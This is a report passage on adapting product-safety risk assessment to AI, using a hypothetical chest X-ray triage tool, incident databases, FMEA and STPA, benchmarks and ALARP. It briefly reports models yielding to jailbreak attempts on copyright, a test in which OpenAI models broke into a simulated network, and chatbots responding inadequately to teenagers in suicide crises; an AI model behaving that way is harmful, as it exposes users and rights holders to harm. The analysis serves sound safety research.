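These definitions affect how many AI incidents are counted. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, counts a "near harm event" as an incident. It would list the self-driving car that ran through the junction as an incident, while the OECD's monitor would list it as a hazard. The IEC's vocabulary is closer to the database's because an incident need not cause harm. It may be called an accident if it does and a near miss if it does not.

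*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. Including hazards raises the OECD's total by 58%. Definitions explain only part of the gap, since the OECD has about six times as many entries even without hazards. People review each entry in the AI Incident Database, while the OECD collects news reports automatically.

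According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models label each news event, and the individual articles about it, as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. If the labels conflict, the event gets the most common label among its articles. An event with three articles is therefore classified as a hazard if two of them are labelled hazards, even if the third reports actual harm. An event's label thus depends partly on what journalists chose to write about.

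In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. The hazards dated 1 December included:

- a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values
- a stress test by the credit rating agency Fitch, which had not led to any downgrades
- a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put an AI data centre into orbit

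The first two of these were forecasts. The data centre could become a hazard in the product-safety sense once it was in orbit, for example as a source of debris, but none of these was a near miss.

The same day's incidents included a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. The monitor combined this test with real attacks on Canadian government services in one entry, and a separate entry appears to cover some of the same attacks. A safety engineer would treat the test as a way of finding a hazard, not as harm that had already happened.

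Anyone using the monitor to study trends should separate incidents from hazards. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) analyses them together, so growth in a theme such as cyberattacks could come from more warnings as well as more attacks. Trend studies should also account for growth in AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the monitor, reported that incidents were rising in number but had stayed stable as a share of AI-related events.

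*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclose. It avoids the problem by keeping only events in which harm occurred. That suits a study of actual harm but leaves out near misses, which other industries use to prevent accidents. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require blame-free investigation of near misses, and that the Basel II banking rules treat near-miss data as input to risk management.

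EU lawmakers also limited the AI Act's definition of a serious incident to events that lead to harm. An earlier draft had included events that "might have led" to it.

The OECD could make its figures more useful by listing near misses separately again. Its experts were right that closeness to harm is hard to judge, but it is much easier to check whether an AI system did something dangerous or someone only predicted that it might.

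### Whether a rights violation is a kind of harm

The OECD gradually came to count rights violations as a form of harm. Its 2022 working definition of an AI incident listed infringement of human rights separately from harm to people, property or the environment. A later draft included infringement within harm, with the phrase "including by infringing upon human rights". The 2024 definition lists violations of rights among the harms.

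The hiring program shows why, because it causes a serious wrong that Guide 51's definition of harm almost entirely misses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already counts discrimination and loss of control over personal data as damage, alongside physical and financial damage. Participants in the OECD's workshops added that referring to human rights could cover harms to whole groups. This matters for bias because a rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether age was the reason. The retailer would find the pattern only by comparing the two groups' shortlisting rates.

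The main objection is that if risk combines probability and severity, someone has to decide how severe a rights violation is, and there is no agreed scale. Perset and colleagues' table includes standards that grade physical injury as slight, moderate or severe, and environmental impact as minor or major, but its entry for fundamental rights is "N/A". Without a scale, the retailer cannot say whether its biased program is a greater risk than a warehouse robot that might break a worker's ankle. Some workshop participants also warned that tangible harm from a rights violation can be difficult to show.

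The idea of tolerable risk creates another difficulty. It allows a manufacturer to sell a machine that may still injure a few people, but an employer generally cannot defend unlawful discrimination by showing that it happens rarely.

One reply is that safety law already covers other harms that lack a scale. The same table has "N/A" for psychological harm, but the EU's 2023 General Product Safety Regulation covers risks to mental health. Another reply is that researchers have already proposed scales. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University grades AI harm on five levels, from negligible to critical, and three of them include civil liberties. Harm is "moderate" if people are injured or civil liberties are materially affected.

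That scale also shows how hard the comparison is. It rates the death of a small number of people as "severe", but rates harm to civil liberties that high only when the disruption is at least regional or national. If a faulty face-recognition match sent one innocent person to prison for years, the loss of liberty alone would rank no higher than "moderate", the level for a non-fatal injury.

Under the AI Act, harm to health, property or the environment must be serious to count as a serious incident, but any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights counts, whatever its severity. This gives providers a clear rule for reporting, though it does not help them decide which of two rights risks to reduce first. Perset and Aranda require a "serious violation" for a serious AI incident and leave each jurisdiction to decide what that means.

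Even without an agreed scale, the retailer can record how many people the program treats unfairly, whether the harm recurs each year, and whether a recruiter could reverse it by reviewing the rejected applications. It could use those facts to tell whether a new version of the program is less harmful than the old one. Comparing the harm with a broken ankle would still require a judgment about values, preferably one that involves the people affected. The draft European standard for AI risk management has an annex on fundamental rights.

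The objection is therefore a good reason not to reduce every harm to one number, but it doesn't justify leaving rights out. A retailer that omits discrimination because it cannot grade the severity in effect treats that severity as zero.

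## Setting the intended use and identifying hazards

Guide 51 begins with the intended use because a manufacturer cannot list the ways a product might hurt someone until it knows who will use the product, where and for what. A manufacturer could avoid listing most hazards by describing only careful experts working in ideal conditions, so it must also predict misuse. AI frameworks start in a similar way, but the approach works much better for a system with one purpose than for a general-purpose model.

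### An invented example: ranking chest X-rays

A hypothetical company sells hospitals software that marks each new chest X-ray as urgent or routine and moves the urgent ones to the top of the reading list. Without the software, radiologists (the doctors who interpret the images) read X-rays roughly in order of arrival. The company's statement of intended use covers adults' chest X-rays taken in a hospital. The software changes only the reading order, and a radiologist still reads every image.

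The manufacturer can predict several kinds of misuse by people who mean no harm. A junior doctor on a night shift may take "routine" to mean "normal" and send the patient home. A hospital short of radiologists may let routine images wait for days because the software has supposedly checked them. Someone may run the software on children's X-rays.

In one chain of events, the hazard is that the software wrongly ranks a collapsed lung as routine. The hazardous situation is that the patient waits untreated while the radiologist reads other images. In a collapsed lung, air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Harm follows if this trapped air builds up and presses on the heart, which can kill the patient.

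The chain can also stop before the patient is harmed. The radiologist may reach the image within minutes if the list is short, or a nurse may notice that the patient is struggling to breathe. A manufacturer that recorded only "missed collapsed lung" would probably try to make the software more accurate. If it also recorded the wait as a separate step, it might think of limiting how long any routine image can go unread.

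A different hazard remains even if the software ranks every image as designed. Moving one image up the list moves others down, so a patient with a problem the software cannot recognise, such as a feeding tube in the airway, may wait longer than they would have without the software.

### How Define and Map compare

NIST's Map function includes much of the same work. Organisations record the system's intended purposes, its users and their expectations, the setting, and the assumptions behind all of these, then narrow this down to a targeted scope of application. The X-ray company could reuse most of its statement of intended use here and in the OECD's Define step, which also sets scope and context. NIST also has organisations record potential benefits, and expects them to know enough after Map to make an initial decision on whether to proceed.

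Under the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, what a developer should have foreseen also depends on who the customer is. In one scenario, a company sells a system for monitoring workers to a firm with a reported fine for unlawful union busting, and the firm uses it to find and dismiss union organisers. The OECD holds that the seller contributed to the harm. In a variation, a university obtains the system for research but secretly uses it to monitor its own staff. Here the OECD holds that the seller did not contribute, because neither the stated use nor the customer gave cause for concern. Guide 51 covers how people in general are likely to behave, while the OECD's approach would also have the X-ray company check whether a particular hospital has a history of leaving images unread.

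### General-purpose models and deliberate misuse

A general-purpose language model can summarise medical records, write poems and debug programs. Its developer therefore cannot list the intended uses in enough detail to identify the hazards from them.

Companies that build products on such a model can still do so. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) ran into the problem when they analysed text-to-image platforms in *From Silos to Systems*. Analysing "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they analysed one output, a storyboard for a video. The artist controls the prompt and decides whether to publish, and the platform has filters, so they could identify who might stop harmful content from spreading.

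That solution leaves the model's developer to deal with uses nobody has thought of yet. The OECD acknowledges that general-purpose systems may link a company to harm through hundreds or thousands of business relationships, and advises companies to start with the areas of greatest risk. Frontier developers often start from predefined lists of severe risks, regardless of how the model will be used.

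Deliberate misuse is another problem for the product-safety approach. The misuse that manufacturers are meant to predict under Guide 51 comes mostly from hurried, curious or forgetful people who want the product to work. Under ISO 14971, misuse can be intentional, and the standard also covers cybersecurity. But someone who asks a language model for help making a weapon may use it just as ordinary customers do, by typing a question. Unlike a child at a paper shredder, that person can look for another route if the developer blocks one.

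This justifies adding adversaries to hazard identification, but not abandoning the process. Kapusta and colleagues treat attackers as an external cause of risk and assess them together with other causes. They also warn against splitting the work between teams. In their example, security testers look for familiar software flaws and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical reliability, but neither group notices that someone could manipulate the robot's sensor data to make it move dangerously.

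### Four techniques from safety engineering

Once the manufacturer knows the uses, it needs a method for finding hazards that is more thorough than asking colleagues what worries them.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from a system's parts. As *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes it, a team lists what each component or step has to do, how it could fail and what the effect would be. The team then looks for the causes and for existing checks that could detect the failure. It scores severity, likelihood of occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, and starts with the failures that have the highest numbers. In the paper's description, the detection score rises as detection becomes more likely, which would push easily caught failures up the list. Engineers normally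 give higher detection scores to failures that are harder to detect.

In the X-ray company's FMEA, one component might be the link between the scanner and the software. A possible failure is that images arrive rotated, and the effect is that the software marks a collapsed lung as routine.

Fault tree analysis starts with an unwanted event at the top, such as a patient with a collapsed lung waiting too long, and traces its causes downwards through logic gates. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, for example when the software marks the image routine and nobody on the ward notices that the patient is struggling to breathe. Under an OR gate, one cause is enough, so the software might mark the image routine because it arrived rotated or because the model misread it. If the analysts know how often the lowest events occur, they can calculate the probability of the top one.

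In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts divide a process into steps and use guide words to find departures from the expected operation, as *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, a paper on vehicle safety, explains. The word "no" might suggest an X-ray that never reaches the reading list, "late" a ranking that arrives after the radiologist has gone home, and "other than" a ranking attached to the wrong patient.

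System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the newest of the four. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it on the view that accidents often come from poor control over a whole system, even when every part works. The analysis has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, which states of the system could lead to them, and where the system's boundaries lie. A loss can be anything that people affected by the system value, including privacy.
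2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. Examine each instruction for ways it could be unsafe: someone fails to give it, gives it when they should not, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.
4. Work out why each of these might happen.

In STPA, a "hazard" is a dangerous state of the system, such as an X-ray of a collapsed lung going unread. This is closer to what Guide 51 calls a hazardous situation. STPA analysts also do not estimate likelihood, so a manufacturer that follows Guide 51 still has to estimate it separately.

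In the X-ray example, STPA might uncover a problem that involves no fault beyond the occasional misranking the company already expects. Radiologists read images in the order the software ranks them. A hospital manager sees that urgent cases now move quickly and cuts the night shift. Routine images then wait until morning, including the few collapsed lungs that the software has missed. An FMEA of the software would probably not include the manager, but a control structure for the hospital would. The control structure would also show whether anyone tells the manager how long routine images wait.

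Engineers often combine these methods. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found 11 studies that used fault trees, nine of which paired them with FMEA and two of which used them alone. Six studies used STPA.

### How AI developers look for hazards

AI developers have their own practices, some from computer security and some from human rights work. The table shows five of them applied to the X-ray software.

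| Practice | What people do | What they might find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list | Check the system against known kinds of harm | Lower accuracy for groups with few images in the training data | Problems particular to one hospital |
| Red-teaming | Try to make the system behave badly | Small changes to an image that turn "urgent" into "routine" | Hazards in ordinary, well-meant use |
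| Threat modelling | Ask who might attack, why and by what route | Tampering with images on their way from the scanner | Mistakes by honest staff |
| Impact assessment | Describe whom the system affects and how | Longer waits for patients whose images move down the list | The sequence of events behind a technical failure |
| Consultation | Ask users and affected people | Night staff reading "routine" as "normal" | Rare faults that nobody has met |

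Red-teaming overlaps least with the four engineering techniques because it tests an existing system, while engineers can apply FMEA or STPA to a design. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, note that AI companies use the term both for adopting an attacker's mindset to test security and for trying to elicit harmful outputs. The second activity is closer to stress testing.

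Impact assessment and consultation can identify harms that a component-by-component analysis would miss. The OECD recommends consulting people who may be affected both before and during a project, and suggests letting some of them take part in tests or review the tests. If direct consultation is impossible, a company can consult independent experts, trade unions or human rights defenders. The X-ray company, for example, could learn more about its night-shift problem by talking to ward staff than through adversarial testing of the model.

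These practices mostly lack a way to tell whether the search has covered everything. A red team stops when it runs out of time or ideas, whereas an FMEA team can at least check that it has considered every component on its list, though the list may be incomplete. Kapusta and colleagues suggest a shared database of hazards common in AI systems, which would make a team's search less dependent on its own experience.

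### What happened when researchers tried the older techniques on AI

Koessler and Schuett reviewed techniques that companies could use to assess catastrophic risks from AI. They began with IEC 31010, a standard on risk assessment techniques, and kept techniques that apply to societal harm and can handle rare but extreme events. They left out techniques designed for hardware reliability, though they thought these might become more relevant later. They also left out red-teaming and tests developed specially for AI.

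Their final ten techniques included STPA but not FMEA, HAZOP or fault trees. They thought fault trees on their own were probably too simple for catastrophes that involve politics and economics as well as technical faults. They gave STPA the weakest of their three grades of recommendation, "encouraged", and gave the strongest to risk taxonomies, risk matrices and the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining expert forecasts. The paper is a review, so it did not test whether any of the ten finds hazards a company would otherwise miss.

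In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who might have to use FMEA or STPA. The practitioners came from six companies and worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, with a car tire and a surgical technique as examples, and discussed it for about ten.

The practitioners liked the structure of both FMEA and STPA. They thought FMEA took too little account of how people interact with a system, and that STPA handled this better but would need more training and more cooperation between teams. One product manager said the techniques were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". In an earlier study, Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight participants and were more negative, concluding that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

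The interviews also showed that FMEA is hard to apply to a large neural network. FMEA starts from a list of functions, but the network's functions have no clear boundaries, so a team cannot break the model down into parts as it would a pump. Participants suggested listing the product's uses or the stages of development instead. They also doubted that either technique would work for a language model with no defined application. These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, so the study is better evidence of obstacles to adoption than of how well the techniques work.

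The 2024 study by Rismani and colleagues went further and applied STPA to three kinds of system: an early-warning model for sepsis in premature babies, a program that adjusts insulin doses, and the image generators. The lead author consulted developers of all three, including two researchers over eight months for the insulin program, and drew nine control diagrams.

The steps worked but needed adapting. In the sepsis case, the model was meant to advise doctors, but it would in effect control their decisions if a hospital made its use compulsory. The analysts therefore had to treat the same component as an adviser in one setting and a controller in another. They also added a type of cause that conventional STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system can do faster than the safeguards change. For example, the X-ray software could become unsafe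 if an update changed what it classified as urgent while the hospital kept its old staffing plan.

In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) used STPA on a system close to the X-ray example, in which AI suggests a diagnosis and a doctor decides. They found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. The unsafe actions include a doctor accepting the AI's output without checking it and a doctor ignoring the AI. The analysis excluded poor data and faults in the algorithm, so a manufacturer would need another analysis for those.

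They also proposed warning doctors when two methods of explaining software's classification of an image disagree, since the explanation may then be unreliable. On 40 test images of skin lesions, two methods that highlight the areas influencing the classification had an average overlap of only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treated anything up to 0.4 as low agreement, so the warning would appear for nearly every image, and doctors would probably learn to ignore it. Their example of a useful warning had an overlap of 0.363, well above average. They have not yet tested the design with doctors.

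*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to failures in data, models, tools, organisations and governance, and to attacks. It adds failures in planning and action for AI agents, and failures in communication for groups of agents. This broader list helps when a team cannot divide a neural network into parts, because the team can still analyse the data supply and the tools around the model. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* recommends FMEA before hospitals put clinical AI into use. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

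FMEA takes time and depends on the team's experience. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) therefore had physicists, engineers and developers use four language models to suggest ways that radiotherapy planning software could fail.

The case studies show that engineers can apply STPA to AI and that it draws their attention to people and organisations. Because the 2024 and 2026 analyses had no comparison group, the studies do not show whether STPA finds more hazards than FMEA or an experienced red team would. A better test would have several teams analyse the X-ray software, each with a different technique, and compare their lists of hazards with the problems that later occurred in hospitals.

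### Guidance on ISO 14971 for machine learning

Medical device makers have guidance that applies the established process to machine learning. It began as a 2022 report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, and the US Food and Drug Administration recognised that report (AAMI, 2023). AAMI and the British Standards Institution (BSI) published a joint guide, BS/AAMI 34971, in 2023. The guide was meant from the start to become international guidance, according to BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971*.

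In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification that explains what a manufacturer should consider under each clause of ISO 14971 when a device uses machine learning. It does not change the ISO 14971 process or its requirements.

NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a testing and certification organisation, describes a table of 15 examples as the companion document's main contribution to hazard identification. Each row traces a hazard through a foreseeable sequence of events and a hazardous situation to harm, then lists possible controls. The subjects include data quality, bias, excessive trust in the device, and overfitting, where a model has learned quirks of its training data.

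The X-ray company could use the same format. Suppose most of its training images of collapsed lungs show a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. The software may learn to recognise the tube and then mark untreated patients, who have no tube, as routine. Testing on similar images might not reveal this hazard, because the software would score well on them.

The specification also includes a catalogue of questions for finding hazards, which is not intended as a checklist, and a six-level scale of autonomy. The company would have to use this scale to consider how far its software acts without a person's involvement. In the final draft, ISO (2026) also separated the criteria for accepting a model's performance from those for accepting risk, and advised manufacturers to set the performance criteria at the start, as ISO 14971 already requires for the risk criteria.

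NSF considers the table the most useful part but finds that the guidance rarely gives manufacturers a way to measure a problem or a limit for how much of it is acceptable. For example, the guidance names drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change, but doesn't develop a threshold for detecting it.

The specification excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF calls this boundary leaky, because such models are also machine-learning models under the specification's definition, and many products combine several kinds of model. For instance, the interface that Hagiwara and colleagues built pairs an image classifier with a summary written by a language model. A manufacturer of such a product would have to decide which parts the guidance covers and justify the decision in its risk management file.

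## Estimating risk and deciding what is acceptable

After listing its hazards, the X-ray company has to estimate how much harm each is likely to cause and decide whether that much is acceptable. ISO 14971 provides a structure for the estimate but does not set a figure for the acceptable level.

### Two probabilities and a severity

Manufacturers who follow ISO 14971 set the severity of a harm against its probability, which they often split in two, as *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) explains. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm. The probability of harm is their product:

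P = P1 × P2

Suppose hospitals run 100,000 chest X-rays a year through the software, and 1,000 of them (1%) show a collapsed lung. The software wrongly marks 5% of these as routine, so 50 patients wait when they should not. P1 is therefore 50 in 100,000 scans. If doctors think a missed patient has a 10% chance of serious harm, P2 is 0.1. The company should then expect 5 serious harms a year, or 5 in 100,000 scans.

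The split is useful because different people know about each half. Testers can measure the miss rate by running the software on X-rays with known diagnoses, but emergency doctors can better judge what happens to a patient who waits. The two halves also have different controls, since a better model lowers P1 and a limit on waiting times lowers P2.

The split also shows where the estimate is weakest. If the 5% miss rate comes from a test on 1,000 collapsed lungs, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.8% to 6.5%. If the doctors can say only that P2 lies between 3% and 30%, the company should expect somewhere between 1 and 20 serious harms a year. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about P2, so a larger test set would hardly narrow it. The company would learn more by studying what happened to patients who had to wait.

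Some practitioners reject the split between P1 and P2. In Bills and O'Leary (2023), *Probability of Occurrence*, an online exchange between medical device specialists, O'Leary calls the split a teaching device that nobody should use in practice, and points out that it comes from an annex that creates no requirements. It can also be hard to decide where the hazardous situation begins. If the company counts only patients who wait more than an hour as being in a hazardous situation, P1 falls and P2 rises. P1 × P2 stays the same if both estimates use the same starting point, but it will be wrong if the testers use one and the doctors another.

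An accuracy figure cannot replace this calculation. If the software marked every X-ray as routine, it would be right about collapsed lungs 99% of the time, because only 1% of patients have one. But it would miss all 1,000 collapsed lungs each year, and at the same P2, 100 of those misses would lead to serious harm.

*Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* (Haimerl and Reich, 2025) weights missed diagnoses and false alarms by the harm each does. In its calculations, changing the ratio between the two weights by a factor of ten raised the overall risk by as much as 196%. Most of the 30 recent papers on medical classifiers that Haimerl and Reich sampled did not account for such differences in harm.

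### Risk matrices

Many companies put their estimates into a risk matrix, a grid with severity on one side and probability on the other. Each risk goes into a cell, and the cell's colour or score determines whether the company must act. Elahi (2022), in *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices*, gives example scales for rating failures in FMEA, and a matrix could use the same ones:

| Rank | Severity | Probability |
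|---|---|---|
| 5 | Death | 1 in 1,000 or more |
| 4 | Permanent impairment or irreversible injury | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Injury that needs medical or surgical treatment | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | Temporary injury that needs no such treatment | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort | Less than 1 in a million |

The X-ray company's 5 in 100,000 gets probability rank 3. Probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 9 in 100,000 would get the same rank, although the higher one would harm nine times as many patients as the lower. But a small change near the edge of a band can move a risk into a different cell.

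Many companies score risks by multiplying the probability and severity ranks, but this treats equal changes in probability unequally. Each step on the probability scale stands for a tenfold change, yet going from rank 1 to rank 2 doubles the score, while going from rank 4 to rank 5 raises it by only a quarter. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) similarly questions whether it is meaningful to multiply ratings to get the risk priority numbers in FMEA, and adds that the ratings are subjective because reliable data is often missing.

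A company can also make a risk look smaller by dividing it up. Suppose ten different causes, such as rotated images or the absence of a chest drain, each account for five of the 50 missed patients. If the company enters each cause separately, every entry has a probability of 0.5 in 100,000 and drops to rank 2, though the same number of patients come to harm. Under Guide 51, a company estimates the risk from each hazard separately, so it can easily do this by accident. It should therefore also add up the risks that lead to the same harm.

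Risk matrices remain popular because they are quick to use and don't require precise data. A company can avoid some of their faults by writing the estimate and its range beside each cell, so nobody has to rely on the colour alone.

### Why software faults resist probability estimates

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because pumps wear out, and they can count the failures among thousands of similar pumps. Software does not wear out, but a coding error is in every copy from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. To estimate the probability of that failure, engineers would need to know how often those conditions occur and which errors they have not yet found.

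BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software*, a technical report from 2009, advises manufacturers to focus on finding ways software could contribute to a hazardous situation and then, in most cases, to judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave similar advice in 2023. It warned that unrealistically low probabilities can lead manufacturers to choose the wrong safeguards, and told those who assume the worst case to set the probability of software failure to 1.

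A software failure does not always cause harm. If a coding error marked every collapsed lung as routine, all 1,000 patients would wait, but with a P2 of 10%, about 100 of them would suffer serious harm. The company would then look for protection outside the software, such as a rule that a radiologist must read every routine image within two hours.

Other engineers think the pessimism goes too far. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) cites reliability estimates from the 1990s for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. It argues that large numbers of tests can support a numerical claim if the test inputs match those the software will receive in service.

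A machine-learning model can fail because of ordinary coding faults, for which the FDA's worst case is a sensible starting point. But most of its misses occur because it has learned an imperfect rule and patients vary. The company can estimate how often this happens from a sample of patients, as it would for a blood test. The 5% miss rate is one such estimate, and it is valid only while the hospital's patients, scanners and software version resemble those in the test.

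### What the AI frameworks ask for

The OECD and NIST both ask for likelihood and severity, but neither supplies a method comparable to P1 × P2.

The OECD divides severity into scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediability (whether anyone can put it right). In the X-ray example, a missed collapsed lung is grave and sometimes irreversible but affects few people. The longer wait for everyone whose image moves down the list is minor but affects thousands. The OECD has no formula for comparing the two harms, but it expects the company to monitor both and to have a process for responding to whichever the company considers more significant at the time.

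This approach suits the OECD's purpose, which is to help companies with many problems decide what to address first. ISO 14971 instead requires the manufacturer to decide whether each risk is acceptable. A company could rank its risks correctly under the OECD's guidance and still not know whether to sell the software.

NIST's Measure function accepts quantitative, qualitative or mixed methods, so the company could record "5 in 100,000" or "low". Kapusta and colleagues likewise require developers to assess risks but deliberately let them choose the technique. This flexibility helps when a harm, such as loss of trust, is hard to quantify. But it also allows two companies to follow the same framework and produce estimates that nobody can compare.

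### Why a benchmark score is not a probability of harm

AI developers have plenty of numbers, but most come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A typical safety benchmark consists of harmful requests, and its score is the share that the model refuses. A 95% refusal rate on such a benchmark does not mean that the risk is 5%.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% mainly or only report pass or failure rates. Just 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. About two thirds of the 210 test single exchanges, although real conversations can go on for many turns.

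A benchmark measures only part of P1. It gives the probability of a bad answer to a request like those in the test. To estimate P1, the developer also needs to know how often users send such requests. The benchmark doesn't measure P2, which depends on whether the user believes the answer, acts on it and hurts somebody.

Yu and colleagues supply the missing part of P1 by multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries on that subject. They took the second figure from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots. Their results for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, are equivalent to:

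| Subject | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The model would let through almost ten times as many requests for sexual content as for violence, even though the refusal rates look similar. These counts don't measure risk, because they leave out severity and P2. For example, eleven bad answers about self-harm might do more damage than thousands of explicit stories.

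The calculation also assumes that test requests are about as hard to refuse as real ones. Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. That makes sense for dangers the benchmark omits. But many benchmarks use requests that researchers designed to trick the model, so the failure rate could be lower among ordinary users.

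### Turning test results into risk estimates

Probabilistic risk assessment goes further than adjusting a score. Engineers break an accident down into a chain of events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates while keeping track of how uncertain they are. Yu and colleagues tried a rough version of this on copyright, to work out what a model's failures might cost a medium-sized chatbot company in a year:

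1. The company has 1,000 daily users who each send about ten queries, or 3.65 million queries a year.
2. About 1% of queries use known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, gives in to about 0.6% of such attempts when they concern copyright.
4. About 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit.
5. A typical award is $31,591.

Multiplying these gives about $14,000 a year, which the researchers round to $10,000. The result rises to about $1 million with very high awards of $2.9 million, and to about $10 million with typical awards and a million daily users. The researchers present the exercise as an illustration and acknowledge that some inputs are weak. For instance, they had no figure for the share of tricks that concern copyright, so they counted all of them.

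The result is probably too low because of one input, the $31,591 award. That figure is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, but an expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards pull upwards. If the awards roughly follow a log-normal distribution with the reported spread, the average is about 13 times as high, and the expected loss is well over $100,000. The same problem affects any estimate of rare disasters, because most of the expected harm may come from cases that a "typical" figure leaves out.

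The copyright estimate also concerns the company's own money, so it belongs with ISO 31000 rather than product safety. A second example from the same researchers is closer to Guide 51. They tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental health crises. They then combined the results with survey data on how common each problem is, how many teenagers use chatbots for such advice, and which chatbots they use. They drew on expert judgement to weight severity, assigning 0.1, 0.4 and 1 to three levels of need.

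For suicide attempts that result in injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated that the OpenAI model's potential harm was about 14 times as high, mainly because they assumed it had about 20 times as many of these conversations. Their estimate of potential harm per conversation is higher for Claude. A parent choosing a chatbot would need the estimate per conversation, while a regulator deciding which company to inspect first would need the total.

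These numbers depend on many assumptions, including how often teenagers have such conversations. A language model graded the responses, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a sample of only 30. The researchers state that their measure does not estimate the probability of harm or the number of people harmed. In ISO 14971 terms, they came close to estimating P1 but had no data for P2.

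Even so, a rough estimate like this is more useful than a score alone, because other people can see each assumption and replace it. If a hospital or clinic later measured how often a poor response leads to an injury, the researchers could use that figure in the calculation.

### Tolerable risk in Britain

Once a company has an estimate, it must compare it with a tolerable level, for which Guide 51 gives no number. Britain has a more detailed approach, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), its workplace safety regulator, sets out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. It gives guideline figures for risks of death:

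| Who is at risk | Guideline |
|---|---|
| A worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| A member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Either | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year |
| People near a major industrial site | Intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year |

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains what a company must do in each region if its site holds large quantities of dangerous substances. In the top region, the company must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. In the bottom region, it can usually rely on established good practice. In between, it must show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

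The ALARP test comes from British court rulings. In the rulings HSE quotes, the person responsible weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. A company may refuse a safety measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the company must subtract its own savings, such as those from less damage to its equipment, when it calculates the cost.

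Suppose a two-hour limit on reading routine X-rays would prevent four of the five serious harms a year at a cost of £400,000, and that preventing one such harm is worth £500,000. The benefit is £2 million, so hospitals should introduce the limit. If preventing the fifth harm cost £700,000, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the measure, but ALARP would probably still require it because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. ALARP probably would not require the measure if it cost £20 million.

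EU medical device law is stricter about cost. Haimerl and Reich explain that manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible, unless going further would worsen the balance of risk and benefit. They call this the ALARP principle, but the EU rule does not mention gross disproportion or allow a manufacturer to stop because a measure is expensive.

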